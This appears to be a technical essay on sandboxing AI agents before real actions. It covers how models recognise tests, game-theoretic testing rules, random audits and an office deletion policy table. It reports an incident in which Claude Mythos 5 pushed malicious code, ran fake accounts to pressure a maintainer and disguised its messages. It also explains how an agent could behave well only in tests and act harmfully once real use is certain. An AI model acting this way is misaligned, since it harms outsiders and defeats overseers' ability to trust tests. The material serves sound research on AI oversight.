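Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not it acts on the difference. This ability alone doesn't make a sandbox misleading, so the overseer also needs to know whether the model considers that it might be in a test when nobody mentions one, and whether it then behaves differently.

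Recognising the sandbox can't change a call the agent has already written. If the gate runs the finished deletion call on a copy, d stays at 90% whatever the agent believes. Recognition matters when the agent does a task in the sandbox and then repeats it on the real system. Suppose the office's agent now tidies a copy of the database first, and the gate lets it tidy the real one if the copy looks right. The other figures stay the same.

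### Telling a test from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions to 12 models. Of these records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five differently worded questions about where the record came from. The model's score for that record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

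The researchers summarised the results with a measure called AUROC. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real case, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(test scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

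Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when someone asks is unlikely to do so unasked. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The question may also make a model suspicious, and AUROC corrects for this only if suspicion raises every score equally. The real cases came from public collections, which may not resemble any particular company's work.

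Two design choices can noticeably change the results of such a test. The choice of model used to produce the real sessions accounted for 11% of the variation in those sessions' scores, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. Asking all models the same questions, instead of the best questions for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08, while the best and worst of the 12 models differed by only 0.13.

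How easily a model recognises a test also depends on the test's design. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify that model's own conversations. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated deployments, in which the model writes a new reply to a real conversation, came much closer to real use, with rates on this measure and two others within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

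Even a model this good at recognising tests would often be wrong when it labelled a session a test. If 1% of its sessions were tests and it labelled sessions the same way, about 84% of the sessions it called tests would be real work.

A model may recognise a test from the task or from the environment. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues took tasks from their institute's real coding sessions and had models repeat them in a simulated environment. When the models had to pick the simulated session from a pair, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests than real work did. The office has an advantage here because it rehearses the task the agent will do for real.

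A sandbox's owner can misjudge how much it reveals. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which the institute ran the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

### Raising the question unprompted

Researchers search a model's written reasoning to find out whether it considers, unprompted, that it might be in a test. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests and 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might oversee or grade it in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

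Models differ widely in how often they mention that they might be in a test. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of runs when it reasoned in writing first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Yet Opus 4.5 was slightly better at recognising these tests when asked.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 simulated cybersecurity exercises that were really alignment tests. The model raised that possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercises, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

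A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without writing so. A model may also mention a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of the company's internal use. In their exercises, models often wrote in the same run both that an internet service was real and that it was simulated. An overseer who reads "this is probably a test" therefore learns little about where the agent is or what it will do next.

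### Whether behaviour changes

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness and its effects across 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation. For example, a model's skill at recognising test conversations did not predict how clearly its internal activity distinguished tests from real use.

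The exception was a strong negative correlation (−0.79) between how well models recognised tests and how much they changed their behaviour when a harmful request came with a different description of the situation. This is evidence against treating a high AUROC as a sign that a model behaves differently when observed. However, most of the models were small, and the requests came in single prompts instead of long agent tasks.

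The same researchers also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with several descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of requests in the original wording, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real and 13.2% when it mentioned a grader. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one case. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, so most models showed no clear change.

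In a test of one DeepSeek model with 2,587 pairs of prompts, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the prompt called the task hypothetical. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. A company that counted only refusals would therefore have overestimated the harm.

Wording can affect a model for reasons unrelated to testing, so Nayan and colleagues also altered a model's internal activity directly. They found the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguishes tests from real use and shifted it while the model worked. Harmful requests succeeded more often when they shifted it towards "test" and less often when they shifted it towards "real use", with changes of up to 7.5 percentage points. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

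This is good evidence that a model's internal sense of being in a test can cause it to behave differently. The usual worry is that models behave better when tested, but this model behaved worse when its internal activity indicated a test. Mentioning a grader, however, made the models more careful. An overseer who knows only that an agent recognises the sandbox therefore can't predict whether the sandbox will make it look better or worse than it is.

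### The AISI incident and its replay

In AISI's incident of July 2026, described earlier, an agent treated real people as part of an exercise. AISI had deliberately given all the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from a sandbox. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

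In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

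In some runs, a faulty task description made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. That may have pushed the agent towards outsiders, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the run from just before the malicious submission. They gave the model a summary of its work up to that point, removed misleading wording such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. Another model simulated all the tools, so nothing reached the internet.

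With about four additions telling it what was true, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the exercise, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. A further section explicitly telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25.

The mismatch also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

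Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Its invalid arguments all supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. In one circular argument, it reasoned that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. The researchers had no detailed information about the model's training, so their explanation of how this habit arose is a hypothesis.

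A weakness of the replay is that its maintainer really was simulated, so a model that noticed this could have attacked knowing that nobody would be hurt. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis. In a separate set of simulated exercises, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 did so in under 10%, and it had already attacked a real person in the original incident, so the objection is much weaker in its case.

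That separate set contained 100 exercises, each with a target that the model was allowed to attack and outsiders that it was not. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, so their lower rates may mean that they are safer or that they are better at recognising this kind of test.

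Anthropic attributes a related improvement, a decline in biased reasoning across its models, to changes in training, and offers some evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the lower attack rate comes from better alignment. For the same reason, a clean sandbox run is weaker evidence if the agent could tell it was in a sandbox.

### How a lower detection rate changes the decision

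Suppose the office agent behaves better on the copy than on the real database, so d falls from 90% to 30%. Of 1,000 tidying jobs, 20 would delete the wrong records on the real database. The sandbox flags only 6 of these and misses 14. It also clears 931 of the 980 correct jobs, so 945 jobs pass and 14 of them are wrong. After a clean run, the chance that the deletion is wrong is therefore 1.5%, only slightly below the 2% before the run and still far above the 0.40% line for allowing the permanent deletion.

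| Detection rate | p after a clean run | Sandbox the permanent deletion | Sandbox the recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21% | +$81 | +$174 |
| 82% | 0.39% | +$1 | +$169 |
| 60% | 0.85% | −$219 | +$154 |
| 30% | 1.5% | −$519 | +$133 |

The dollar figures assume that the gate allows the deletion after a clean run. A run on the permanent deletion starts to pay for itself when d is about 82%, so at 30% the company should block the deletion and save the $5. A company that still believed d was 90% would allow the deletion after a clean run and lose $519 on average.

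The recoverable deletion is much less sensitive to d. Allowing it without a run is worth $127, so a run still adds about $6 when d is 30%, and it is worth its cost as long as d is above about 21%. An overseer who suspects that the agent recognises the sandbox can therefore keep sandboxing actions that the company can undo and block the permanent ones.

An agent that behaves worse on the copy than it would for real harms the decision less than one that behaves better there. If it did something alarming on the copy in 25% of the cases where it would have acted correctly for real, f would rise from 5% to 25%, and the value of sandboxing the permanent deletion would fall from $81 to $42. The value would reach zero only when f was about 46%. Each percentage point of f costs about $2, compared with $10 for d.

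Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the agent wrote that it was in a simulation, because models make the same statement when their targets are real. The office figures support this recommendation. If the gate ignored flags where the agent made that statement, and these were more than about 9% of the wrong deletions that the run flagged, d would fall below 82% and the run would no longer be worthwhile.

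### Measuring the fall on one's own system

The company can split the detection rate into a part that depends on the sandbox and a part that depends on the agent:

d = k × d₀ + (1 − k) × f

Here d₀ is the detection rate when the agent behaves on the copy as it would for real, and k is the share of its real wrong actions that it would also take on the copy. Otherwise it behaves properly on the copy, and the run raises a flag only as often as it would for a right action. With d₀ at 90% and f at 5%, if d falls to 30%, k is about 29%. For the permanent deletion, k has to be at least about 90%.

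The company can estimate these quantities as follows.

1. Run deletions that it knows to be wrong on the copy, without involving the agent. The share that the sandbox flags is d₀.
2. Have the agent do ordinary tasks from the office's logs on the copy. Then ask separate copies of the same model to tell these sessions from real ones, using several wordings, and calculate the AUROC. The real sessions should come from the same model, because of the effect that Li and colleagues found.
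3. Choose a rule that the agent sometimes breaks and whose violation does no lasting harm, such as asking before it archives a record. Assign similar tasks at random to the copy and the real system, with the same instructions, history and permissions. Dividing the rate of violations on the copy by the rate on the real system gives an estimate of k.
4. Compare two identical copies in the same way. They should show no difference, so any gap between them measures the noise in the test. Nayan and colleagues used a similar control, and their harmless, identical prompts gave results only 0.14 percentage points apart on average.
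5. Repeat some of the sandbox runs with a statement that they are a test. If the violation rate changes, the agent's behaviour depends on what it believes, and k could fall if a later model recognises the copy more easily.
6. Calculate d from the formula, and repeat the measurement whenever the model, the instructions or the sandbox changes.

Random assignment matters in the third step. If the company instead repeated only real sessions in which the agent had broken the rule, the agent would break it less often on the copy by chance alone, and the company would wrongly conclude that the agent had recognised the sandbox.

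A large fall can be detected with relatively few runs. If the agent breaks the rule in 10% of real tasks and k is 29%, about 200 runs in each setting will usually reveal the difference. Showing that k is above 90% is much harder, and would take at least 4,800 runs in each setting even if the agent behaved identically in both. If the agent breaks the rule half the time, about 540 runs in each setting would be enough. A small company may therefore be able to detect serious recognition effects but not rule out the smaller ones that matter for a permanent deletion.

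### What remains unmeasurable

The estimate of k comes from minor violations, but the company wants to know about serious ones. An agent might ignore a filing rule everywhere but be careful about destructive actions only when it thinks someone is watching. The company can't check this directly without letting the agent delete valuable records for real.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as its models later showed in the incidents the company investigated.

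The sandbox can fail completely even when the AUROC is near 0.5. Suppose 5% of real sessions contain something that proves they are real, and the other 95% look exactly like the sandbox. A model that used this proof to identify real sessions would have an AUROC of only 0.525, which the company would mistake for guessing. If the agent took wrong actions only in that 5% of sessions, it would take none in the sandbox, and k would be zero. The test with a harmless rule would also miss this failure if the agent broke that rule equally often in real sessions and in the sandbox.

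A company that can't measure k precisely can still check whether its decision depends on the exact value. For the recoverable deletion, a sandbox run is worth doing as long as k is above about 19%, so a rough estimate will do. For the permanent deletion, the company should not let the agent repeat the task on the real database without evidence that k is above 90%. If it lacks that evidence, it can instead apply the changes recorded on the copy, which gives the agent no second chance to behave differently.

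## Choosing a rule for an agent that adapts to it

So far the detection rate d has been a fixed number that the company measures once. This works as long as the agent behaves the same way whatever rule the gate follows. If the agent's behavior depends on the rule, so does d, and a rate measured under one rule can be badly wrong under another.

Suppose a harmful agent is caught misbehaving in half of all sandbox runs, and the company decides to require nine clean runs instead of one. If the agent did not change its behavior, it would pass all nine only 0.2% of the time. If it adapted to the new rule, it would misbehave in fewer runs and pass about 39% of the time. The company can use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to calculate this response and choose a rule that accounts for it.

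As in the last section, this matters when the agent does a task in the sandbox and then repeats it on the real system.

### One run or several

Take an agent that wants to do harm but can't tell the sandbox from the real system and doesn't remember earlier runs. It can't plan to behave on the copy and do harm for real. It can only choose a probability q of doing harm each time it acts. Assume that a run always flags harm and that the gate then blocks the real task. The agent succeeds only if it behaves in the sandbox and then does harm for real:

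Chance of success = (1 − q)q

An agent that always does harm never gets past the sandbox, and one that never does harm achieves nothing. The best it can do is to set q at 50%, which succeeds 25% of the time. If the gate requires n clean runs, the chance of success is (1 − q)ⁿq. This is highest when q is 1/(n + 1), which gives

Maximum chance of success = (1/(n + 1)) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

The last column of the table applies this to the permanent deletion, on the pessimistic assumption that such an agent is responsible for all of the 2% of deletions that would be wrong. Each run costs $5 and falsely flags 5% of proper work, independently of the other runs.

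| Clean runs required | Agent's best q | Chance that the runs catch it | Chance that its harm succeeds | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | −$55 |
| 3 | 25% | 58% | 10.5% | +$64 |
| 5 | 17% | 60% | 6.7% | +$76 |
| 9 | 10% | 61% | 3.9% | +$55 |

Extra runs hardly improve the chance of catching the agent, which never exceeds 63%. They help mainly by making the agent do harm less often, since an agent that has to pass nine runs can risk doing harm only 10% of the time. Halving the harm takes roughly twice as many runs, whereas with a fixed detection rate each extra run would remove the same share of the remaining harm. Five runs are best for the office, because the false alarms and cost of any further runs outweigh the harm they prevent.

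The test described earlier for k compares how often the agent breaks a rule on the copy and on the real system. It would not detect this agent, which misbehaves equally often on both but on different occasions.

Imperfect inspection somewhat improves the agent's odds. If a run flags only a share d₀ of harmful conduct, the chance of success after one run is (1 − d₀q)q. When d₀ is 90%, the agent's highest chance of success rises from 25% to 28%. When d₀ is below 50%, the agent does best by doing harm every time.

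### The same game with malware

*Anti-Malware Sandbox Games* (Sikdar, Ruan et al., 2022) analyses this game for antivirus software. The antivirus developer first commits to a way of choosing sandboxes. The malware developer studies it and decides how often the malware should attack in each type of environment. The antivirus software then runs the program in a sandbox. If the program doesn't attack there, it then runs on the real machine, where it follows the same strategy because it can't tell the real machine from the sandbox.

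When every machine has the antivirus software and each sandbox imitates the machine it protects, the malware's best strategy is to attack half the time. The software then protects 75% of machines, and the remaining 25% matches the result of the one-run game. The 75% includes machines that the malware reaches but where it stays inactive.

Sandboxes don't always match the machines they protect. In the paper's example, 40% of machines are type A and 60% type B.

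| Type of sandbox | Malware's best strategy | Machines protected |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | Attack only on A | 60% |
| A 40% of the time, B 60% of the time | Attack only on one type, if it can't randomise | 76% |
| A 40% of the time, B 60% of the time | Attack half the time on both types, if it can randomise | 75% |
| Same type as the machine | Attack half the time on both types | 75% |

A developer who always uses B sandboxes leaves every type A machine exposed to malware that attacks only on A. If the developer chooses the sandbox type at random, that malware succeeds only when the sandbox is B and the machine is A, which happens 60% × 40% = 24% of the time. Malware that attacks only on B also succeeds 24% of the time.

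A sandbox that matches the real system would work even better against malware that can't randomise, because such malware either attacks in both places and gets caught, or attacks in neither. Using several kinds of sandbox is therefore mainly a substitute for making one realistic. The office can copy its own database, so it gains more from making that copy accurate than from adding other kinds of sandbox.

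Sikdar and colleagues also prove that if the software is on at most half of all machines, it can protect every machine that has it, because malware then does best by always attacking and so always gets caught in the sandbox. But when exactly half the machines are defended, the malware infects the other half, whereas it infects only a quarter when all of them are defended. A company that sandboxed half its agent's jobs would be like someone who owns all the machines, since it would suffer the harm in the other half.

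### A thousand tests before ten thousand uses

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI coding assistant. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means it prefers to write code with security holes once it is in real use. The company gives it 1,000 tests and releases it only if none of them reveals a security hole. After release, people use it 10,000 times.

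How much the tests prove depends on how a misaligned assistant behaves. The third column below applies Bayes' rule to the second. The last row assumes that the assistant never recognises a test but recognises one real use in 1,000.

| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned | Security holes if released |
|---|---|---|---|
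| Does harm 1% of the time, whatever the rule | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Never recognises tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Sometimes recognises real use | 100% | 50% | 10 |

The first row is the naive argument that a harmful system would have done harm in at least one of 1,000 tests, which assumes that the assistant's conduct is fixed. If the assistant recognises every test, it behaves well in all of them and does harm in every real use, so the company learns nothing from the tests. If it recognises none, it faces the n-run game with n = 1,000 and does harm about once in 1,001 uses.

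Kovařík and colleagues get the 37% by assuming that a misaligned assistant doesn't care whether it does honest work or stays unreleased. Their formula gives very different results if this assumption is slightly wrong. If the assistant dislikes honest work 1% as much as it likes doing harm, it has less reason to earn its release by behaving well, so it does harm more often and passes the tests only about once in 57,000 attempts. If it instead likes honest work a thousandth as much as doing harm, it never does harm, because the risk of failing a test is no longer worth taking. An overseer can't observe preferences this finely, so the 37% is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

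They also consider an assistant that can do some lesser harm the company won't recognise. A misaligned assistant would then never be honest, since it could do this lesser harm without risk. As with the undisclosed aims described earlier, running the same inspection more often would not help.

### Why more tests may add nothing

The last row of the table shows how a rare clue can make a large number of tests ineffective. The assistant can cause harm only when the clue identifies a use as real, so it doesn't risk failing the tests. If the clue identifies one real use in 1,000, the assistant has about 10 safe opportunities in 10,000 uses. It can then do as much harm as an assistant without the clue would do after passing the tests.

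*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) gives the formula behind this result. If an agent is indifferent to honest work and never recognises tests, waiting is its best strategy whenever it can recognise at least 1/(n + 1) of real uses as real, where n is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, one recognisable use in 1,001 is enough. Raising the number of tests to 10,000 would not help, because the agent would behave in all of them.

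If tests often contain clues that they are tests and real use contains no such clues, an agent that sees no clue will conclude that it is probably in real use. It will then do harm whenever it sees no clue, so a test without clues can catch it. Running more tests helps in this case because it raises the chance that at least one has no clues.

Chen and colleagues find two conditions under which testing still works despite such clues. One is that the agent dislikes honest work enough. If it dislikes honest work a ninth as much as it values doing harm, waiting for a use it knows is real is worthwhile only when it can recognize at least 10% of real uses. Below that, waiting would mean too much honest work, so the agent also risks doing harm when it can't tell whether a use is real, and a long enough series of tests catches it.

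The other condition is that anything the agent might observe in real use can also appear in a test. A clue may then suggest real use but never prove it. To gain anything, the agent has to do harm after at least one kind of clue, and that clue will turn up in a test if enough tests are run. For the office, a small improvement to the copy that removes a conclusive sign of real use could therefore be worth more than hundreds more runs.

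### What the agent remembers

These models require the agent to have what game theorists call imperfect recall, meaning that it can't remember what it knew or did earlier. People rarely forget enough for the models to apply, but a company can make many AI agents forget by starting every sandbox run, and then the real task, from the same saved state. This method doesn't work for an agent that keeps notes from one run to the next.

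This uncertainty is easy to destroy by accident. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two agents that could each gain by betraying the other, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Before they choose, the agents watch a simulation of their own encounter. Agents that have just watched it know that their own encounter is the real one, so they have no reason to cooperate. If the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on at every level, no agent can be sure that it is real, and cooperation becomes possible. The result holds for agents that act rationally, and the paper doesn't claim that AI agents do. For the office, this means the company shouldn't show the agent the result of a sandbox run before the real task.

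Chen and colleagues distinguish two benefits of hiding from an agent whether a task is real. The first, screening, is that some misaligned agents reveal themselves in the tests. The second, disciplining, is that misaligned agents that pass still behave well much of the time. An overseer who relies on disciplining could even release an agent that misbehaved in a few tests, because a rule that allows some misbehavior can give the agent a reason to stay just within the limit.

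Disciplining helps little with the permanent deletion. A misaligned agent would be worth using there only if it behaved at least 99.6% of the time. It would agree to behave that often only if it gained over 250 times as much from doing harm as it lost from doing honest work. The company should concentrate on screening instead.

If the agent does remember earlier runs, the overseer can keep it uncertain by varying how many there are. Suppose the company randomly picks a number from 0 to 9 and requires that many clean runs before the real task. An agent that dislikes honest work does best by causing harm at the first opportunity, because waiting might mean doing the real task honestly. The runs then catch it 90% of the time.

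This rule's weakness is that the company must skip the sandbox on one draw in ten. At p = 2%, the company would rather block the permanent deletion than allow it without a sandbox run, so it would be tempted to ignore the draw. Chen and colleagues prove that testing has no value if the agent remembers and the overseer can't commit to following the draw. If the agent forgets, screening it works even without that commitment.

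They also say that all of this applies only if the overseer can simulate the task convincingly and judge the result, and if the agent's objective depends only on what happens outside the simulation. Deleting records can meet the first two requirements, since the overseer can run the deletion on a copy, but negotiating with a customer for several weeks probably can't.

For complicated rules, the overseer needs a computer to work out how the agent would respond. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compare eight algorithms on 61 problems, some of which involve testing an agent in several scenarios before it acts for real. In their simplest example, the overseer tests the agent with 80% probability and, if it passes, tests it once more with the same probability. The agent's payoff is 10 for a harmful act in real use, 1 for an honest act in real use,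 and 0 for failing a test.

The agent's best strategy is to behave about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.4 on average. Always doing harm is worth 2.0, but an agent that starts there and behaves slightly more often does slightly worse. An algorithm that looks only for small improvements can therefore stop at always doing harm and give the overseer a wrong prediction of how the agent would act.

Finding a strategy that is certain to be best is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The commercial solver in the comparison, which guarantees the best answer when it finishes, failed on larger problems. Regret matching, which gives more weight to actions that would have done better so far, was usually faster than ordinary gradient methods and found strategies at least as good. On a testing problem with 4 million positions, one version of regret matching took 7 minutes and ordinary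 gradient descent took 45. The programs calculate how an agent responds to a given rule, so an overseer would have to guess what the agent wants, run the programs for several rules and compare the results.

### Random sandboxing as a deterrent

An overseer who can penalise the agent doesn't need to sandbox every action. Suppose the gate sandboxes a random share s of actions, the agent can't predict which, and a run always detects harm. A harmful act that gets through gains the agent G, and one that the run catches costs it F. The agent's average gain from attempting harm is

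(1 − s)G − sF

This is negative, so the agent does better by behaving, when

s > G/(G + F)

If the agent would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, sandboxing just over 10% of actions is enough to deter it. If the loss equals the gain, the share has to be above 50%. If the agent loses nothing beyond the blocked action, F is zero and random sandboxing doesn't deter it.

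If a sandbox run detects only 90% of harmful acts, the required share of actions to sandbox rises from 10% to about 11%, because the overseer has to divide it by the detection rate. If the result is above 100%, even sandboxing every action won't deter the agent. This correction assumes that the agent can't choose the kinds of harm that a run misses. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives audit rules for a related problem, leaves open how to treat noisy or partial verification and more varied penalties.

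Random sandbox runs are most useful for cheap actions that the gate would otherwise always allow. Sandboxing a random 10% of them at $5 a run adds an average of 50 cents to the cost of each action. Random checks are poorly suited to the permanent deletion, because a single wrong deletion that escaped them would cost $50,000. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by suspicious activity, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

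The formula makes strong assumptions about the agent. The agent has to know the rule, or have had enough experience of it to adjust, and the penalty has to matter to it. A company can withdraw an agent's permissions or replace it with another model, but an agent that aims only to finish its current task loses nothing by this. An outsider who plants instructions in a customer's message may lose almost nothing when a run catches one attempt, and can send another. F is close to zero for both the agent and the outsider.

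A larger penalty F would allow fewer runs, but honest agents would also incur it. In the office example, 73% of the penalties would be for proper work.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive a threshold of the same form. They build on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In their model, the required audit probability is the agent's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its reward for good conduct and its reward when an audit finds misconduct.

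Their model also includes the auditor's incentives. A severe penalty reduces misconduct, so the auditor finds little and has a reason to stop looking. The office would face this problem if it recalculated its rule after every success. If deterrence pushed p for the permanent deletion below 0.03%, the company would stop sandboxing under the earlier formulas, and the agent would no longer have a reason to behave. To keep the deterrent, the company has to fix in advance how often it sandboxes and keep paying for runs that reveal almost nothing.

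Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by adjusting the rewards as training proceeds. They trained a small language model to write programs while another model checked them, and reduced confidently wrong answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. A company that only operates a finished model can't use this method directly, because the penalties it sets don't change the model.

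### Whether present agents fit these models

Present agents probably do not calculate like this. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and in Järviniemi and colleagues' replay, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking despite ample evidence that its target was real. An agent following the strategies above would respond to such evidence. Other models have behaved worse, not better, when they thought a situation was a test. For honest mistakes in particular, a measured detection rate is a better guide than any of these games.

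A system can come to behave well only during tests without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to prevent fast copying, so they measured the organisms' copying rate at particular times and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to copy slowly during the measurements and fast the rest of the time. None of them planned this, but the ones that happened to slow down during the measurements survived. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training pressure alone can also lead AI models to behave differently in tests, and that this is no longer hypothetical.

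Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent reasons about rewards. The office could create the same pressure without training anything. If it keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until the sandbox runs show no faults, it will remove only the faults that appear in the sandbox.

A person may also adapt to the rule. Volkswagen's engineers gave diesel cars software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Malware developers study antivirus products before releasing malware. Someone who plants instructions for an office agent can likewise revise them after each failure, so it is realistic to assume that attackers adapt, even if the agent has no aims of its own.

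The limit in the n-run result applies even to an agent that picks q badly or never thinks about it, because no value of q can achieve more than 25% against one run. The result does require that the agent is equally likely to do harm in the sandbox and on the real system, that its choices are independent, and that the runs detect the harm. These conditions are about behaviour, and the company can test them at least partly.

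Kovařík and colleagues discuss a different objection, that tests will become useless against sufficiently capable systems and create a false sense of safety. Under their model of partial recognition, this could happen because a more capable system may notice more clues that it is being tested. They consider the evidence far from conclusive, since AI may also help to build more realistic tests.

### What each assumption recommends

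The choice of rule depends on which of these descriptions fits the wrong actions that worry the overseer most.

| What the overseer believes | What to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decides whether a run exposes a mistake | More runs | Mistakes that every run misses |
| The agent adapts but can't tell a run from real use | More runs, each from the same saved state | Harm still succeeds up to 3.9% of the time after nine runs |
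| The agent can sometimes tell them apart | More realistic runs | One certain sign of real use may be enough to defeat them |
| The agent knows the rule and has something to lose | Random runs at a share fixed in advance | No effect if getting caught costs the agent nothing |
| The agent can wait for real use, or do harm that no run detects | Block irreversible actions whatever the run shows | Loses the benefit of the right ones |

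An overseer who isn't sure which row applies can calculate what share of the risk an adapting agent would have to cause to change the decision. Suppose the office requires one clean sandbox run before the agent repeats the permanent deletion on the real database, and that the run detects 90% of the wrong deletions an adapting agent doesn't cause. If the adapting agent can't recognise the sandbox, the run is worth requiring as long as that agent causes less than about 59% of wrong deletions. If it always recognises the sandbox and always does harm afterwards, the limit is about 10%.

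Between those limits, the company should spend its money on making the sandbox realistic, since five runs that the agent recognises as tests are no better than one. If it can't make the sandbox convincing and can't rule out a share above 10%, it should block the permanent deletion even after a clean run, but it can still allow the recoverable one.

Limiting what the agent can do also avoids having to guess its strategy. *Friend or Foe* (2025) takes this approach to an AI system whose alignment is unknown, by controlling the system's information and discretion instead of trying to find out through tests whether it is misaligned. The office could let its agent mark records for deletion but not delete them, and have a separate program remove them after 30 days. Even an agent that recognised every sandbox could not then make a deletion permanent by itself.

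## Applying the rule to thousands of actions

A company whose agents make thousands of calls a day can't work out every quantity in the formulas while an agent waits, but it can set limits in advance for each type of action. The gate then only has to estimate p for each call.

### A policy table

The table applies the earlier formulas to six types of office action, using a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% for each type. As in the rest of the example, the figures do not come from a real system.

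| Action | B, L and c | Allow if p is below | Sandbox if p is between | Block if p is above | If the run fails or times out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one record after saving a copy | $5, $50, $5 | 9.1% | Never | 9.1% | No run needed |
| Email a customer | $10, $500, $1 | 0.3% | 0.3% and 14% | 14% | Allow below 2.0% |
| Pay a known supplier | $100, $550, $5 | 2.0% | 2.0% and 60% | 60% | Allow below 15% |
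| Make a first payment to a new account | $100, $9,500, no run | 1.0% | Never | 1.0% | No run needed |
| Delete 12,000 records, recoverable for 30 days | $200, $3,450, $5 | 0.5% | 0.5% and 35% | 35% | Allow below 5.5% |
| Delete 12,000 records permanently | $200, $50,000, $5 | 0.03% | 0.03% and 3.6% | 3.6% | Allow below 0.40% |

Sandboxing a change to a single record costs as much as a correct change is worth, so it is never worthwhile. Sandboxing a first payment to a supplier doesn't help because a copy of the payment system can't show who owns the account. Instead of blocking these payments, the company might refer them to an employee, who can find out by phoning the supplier.

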